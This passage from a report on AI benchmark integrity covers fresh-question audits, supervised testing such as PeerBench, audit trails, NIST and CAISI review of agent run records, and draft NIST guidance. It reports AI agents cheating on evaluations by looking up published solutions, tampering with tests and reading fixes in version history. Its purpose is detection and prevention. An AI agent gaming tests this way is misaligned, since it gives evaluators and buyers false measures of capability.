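New questions can also show whether an old score is too high. Suppose a model gets 85% on 200 public questions and 75% on 200 fresh ones written to match them. The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.040

The 95% interval is therefore 10 ± 1.96 × 4.0, or roughly 2 to 18 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be tiny or very large. With 1,200 questions in each set, about the size of GSM1k, the margin of error would shrink from eight points to about three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also tested more elaborate statistical methods on results from 22 language models and found that in many cases these methods quantify the uncertainty more precisely.

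If leakage caused the whole gap, at least 40% of the public questions must have leaked, by the method used earlier. But the fresh questions may just be harder. Testing models released before the public test can help check this, since they can't have trained on it.

Suppose these older models average 60% on the public questions and 56% on the fresh ones. Their odds of answering correctly fall by about 15%, from 1.5 (60:40) to about 1.27 (56:44). If every model's odds fall by the same proportion on the fresh questions, the audited model's odds would drop from 5.67 to 4.81, and its score from 85% to 83%. Extra difficulty would then explain about two of the ten points. If the older models had instead fallen from 60% to 44%, extra difficulty could explain the entire gap.

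This check can miss a leak if the public test copied its questions from older material. Bansal and Maini note that MMLU draws on practice tests for graduate admissions and medical licensing exams. An older model may have been trained on those practice tests, which would inflate its public score, and an auditor who didn't account for this would attribute too much of the gap to difficulty. Even an accurately measured gap doesn't establish its cause, because the developer may have tuned its prompts on the public questions without training the model on them.

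### An exam with a supervisor

Wohnig and colleagues propose that models take tests the way students take exams, with secret questions, identical conditions and an independent examiner. This would stop developers from choosing a favourable harness and, if the examiner publishes every attempt, from hiding bad results.

Their prototype, PeerBench, works roughly as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test and a scoring program, and registers a hash, a short digital fingerprint of both. Any later change to the files would no longer match the fingerprint.
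2. Every registered model answers the test once.
3. At least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test counts towards the models' scores until it retires. PeerBench then publishes the questions, answers and reviews for anyone to check.

The weight of a test depends on its average rating and its author's reputation:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

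The weighting formula can let established authors get poor tests counted, although Wohnig and colleagues describe it as open to change. A test with an average rating of −0.5 would still have a weight of 0.25 if its author's reputation were 200 or more. The best possible test from an author with no reputation would have a weight of 1.4. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see one another's ratings, so they have a reason to rate as others do.

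The prototype is also less secure than the sealed exam room in the proposal, because developers run their own models and receive the questions over the internet. They could save the questions or answer with a different model from the one they sell.

Supervision also costs money and slows research. Wohnig and colleagues suggest paying for it with submission fees and public funds, and keeping old questions open for practice. They concede that the instant feedback of public leaderboards encourages tinkering that sometimes leads to real research.

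A government body could act as the examiner. Truong and colleagues praise NIST's long-running tests of face recognition, in which NIST keeps the images secret and has no commercial stake in the outcome. In July, NIST launched a broader programme, AITE, which tests models on data their developers can't see (NIST, 2026). It began with three tests and results from a single model. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary and the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST plans to add language processing later, so the programme can't yet replace the leaderboards on which language models compete.

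### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of how people checked the tasks, which tasks they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforced, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remained. If one part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part.

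SWE-bench Pro shows how much a second score could matter. The best model solved 80.3% of the public tasks, but OpenAI judged about 30% of those tasks to be broken. The model's score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72% (50.3 out of 70), if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if all its failures were on broken tasks. Outsiders can't narrow this range without a list of the broken tasks.

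Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as CursorBench, which the coding company Cursor uses to advertise its own models.

Publishing an audit trail takes little extra work if the checks are already done. It helps against careless errors and known leaks, but it depends on the publisher's honesty, because a developer could document every task carefully and still leave out nine of its ten runs.

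### Reading the full record of a run

An agent that looks up an answer or tampers with a test usually leaves traces in the record of its commands and searches. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has language models search these records first, because there are too many for people to read. *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports several kinds of successful cheating, which people then confirmed.

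NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that err toward flagging too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but will never look at a case the reviewers missed. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a reviewer catches 95% of the cheats but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 95 cheats and 495 honest runs, so only about one flag in six will be correct. CAISI reduced false alarms by combining several reviewers and showing them the intended solution. However, solutions distributed for this purpose could end up in training data.

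Sharing records of evaluation runs lets outsiders find problems later. SWE-bench publishes these records for its leaderboard, so when someone discovered that agents could read fixes in a project's version history, others could assess the effect on past runs. CAISI learned from other evaluators' records that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not. A tester who wants to keep some questions secret can share the records for a representative sample.

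CAISI also uses what it finds to close loopholes, which involves trade-offs. It now runs coding tests offline, but allows some internet access in cybersecurity tests because real security researchers need it. In one of these, CVE-Bench, it previously banned agents from looking up any further information about a weakness. It now lets them download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not published attacks.

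Reviewing records does little against memorisation, and AI reviewers make mistakes, as METR's did in the Hugging Face investigation.

### Official guidance

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises testers to report uncertainty, avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers, and think carefully before giving models internet access.

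In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers welcome the draft's suggestion that testers release full records, but ask for more attention to reliability. They evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. The repeated runs they request would also limit selective disclosure, because a developer who reports all five results can't present only the luckiest one.

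*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's work, recommends that testers adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions, report results on another, and record the settings they discarded. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

As a starting point, the network suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final result, which protects against tuning but makes the result much less precise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

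Both documents are voluntary, so they will mostly help testers who already want to be careful. Buyers and reviewers can also use them to decide what to ask a developer.

### Has any remedy reduced gaming?

Strict instructions not to cheat are among the easiest remedies to apply and have the clearest measured effect. In the Dreadnode experiment, they cut the share of runs with a cheating attempt from 33.0% to 8.5%.

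There is much less evidence for the other remedies. Wohnig and colleagues credit LiveBench with showing that regular updates slow leakage, but give no figures. Truong and colleagues rely on economic models and case studies, and Ganhotra on examples of benchmarks that failed. CAISI's reviews detected cheating after it had happened. Discarding those runs corrects the score but doesn't make later agents less likely to cheat. None of these studies or reviews measured how common gaming was before and after a remedy.

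Measuring whether a remedy reduces gaming would be difficult, because detected cases could also fall if developers or agents got better at hiding what they did. Repeated audits might help. If the gap between scores on public and fresh questions shrank across many models after a benchmark introduced a remedy, the remedy would be a plausible cause.

The table leaves out dishonest votes, which need separate defences such as Arena's filters for unusual voters. None of the remedies in the table does much about practice on similar tasks. Giving every model the same extra training, where possible, addresses this problem more directly.

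| Remedy | Leaked questions | Practice on similar tasks | Choosing the best set-up or result | Cheating by agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret questions | Prevents, unless they escape during testing | May discourage | No effect | Removes published solutions, not other loopholes |
| Public design, secret questions | Same as secret questions | May discourage | No effect | Same as secret questions |
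| Regularly replaced questions | Limits how long a leak is useful | Little effect | No effect | Makes solutions harder to find |
| Audit with fresh questions | Detects large leaks | Misses | May detect tuning to the public questions | May detect use of published solutions |
| Supervised testing | Prevents if the test is truly sealed | Little effect | Prevents if the examiner publishes every result | Depends on how well the examiner closes loopholes |
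| Audit trail | Discloses known leaks | Little effect | Reveals only what the publisher reports | Helps if it includes records of runs |
| Review of full records | Usually misses memorised answers | Misses | Misses runs that nobody shares | Detects many cases |
| Official guidance | Recommends precautions | Little effect | Recommends separate tuning data and full records | Recommends clear rules and reviews |
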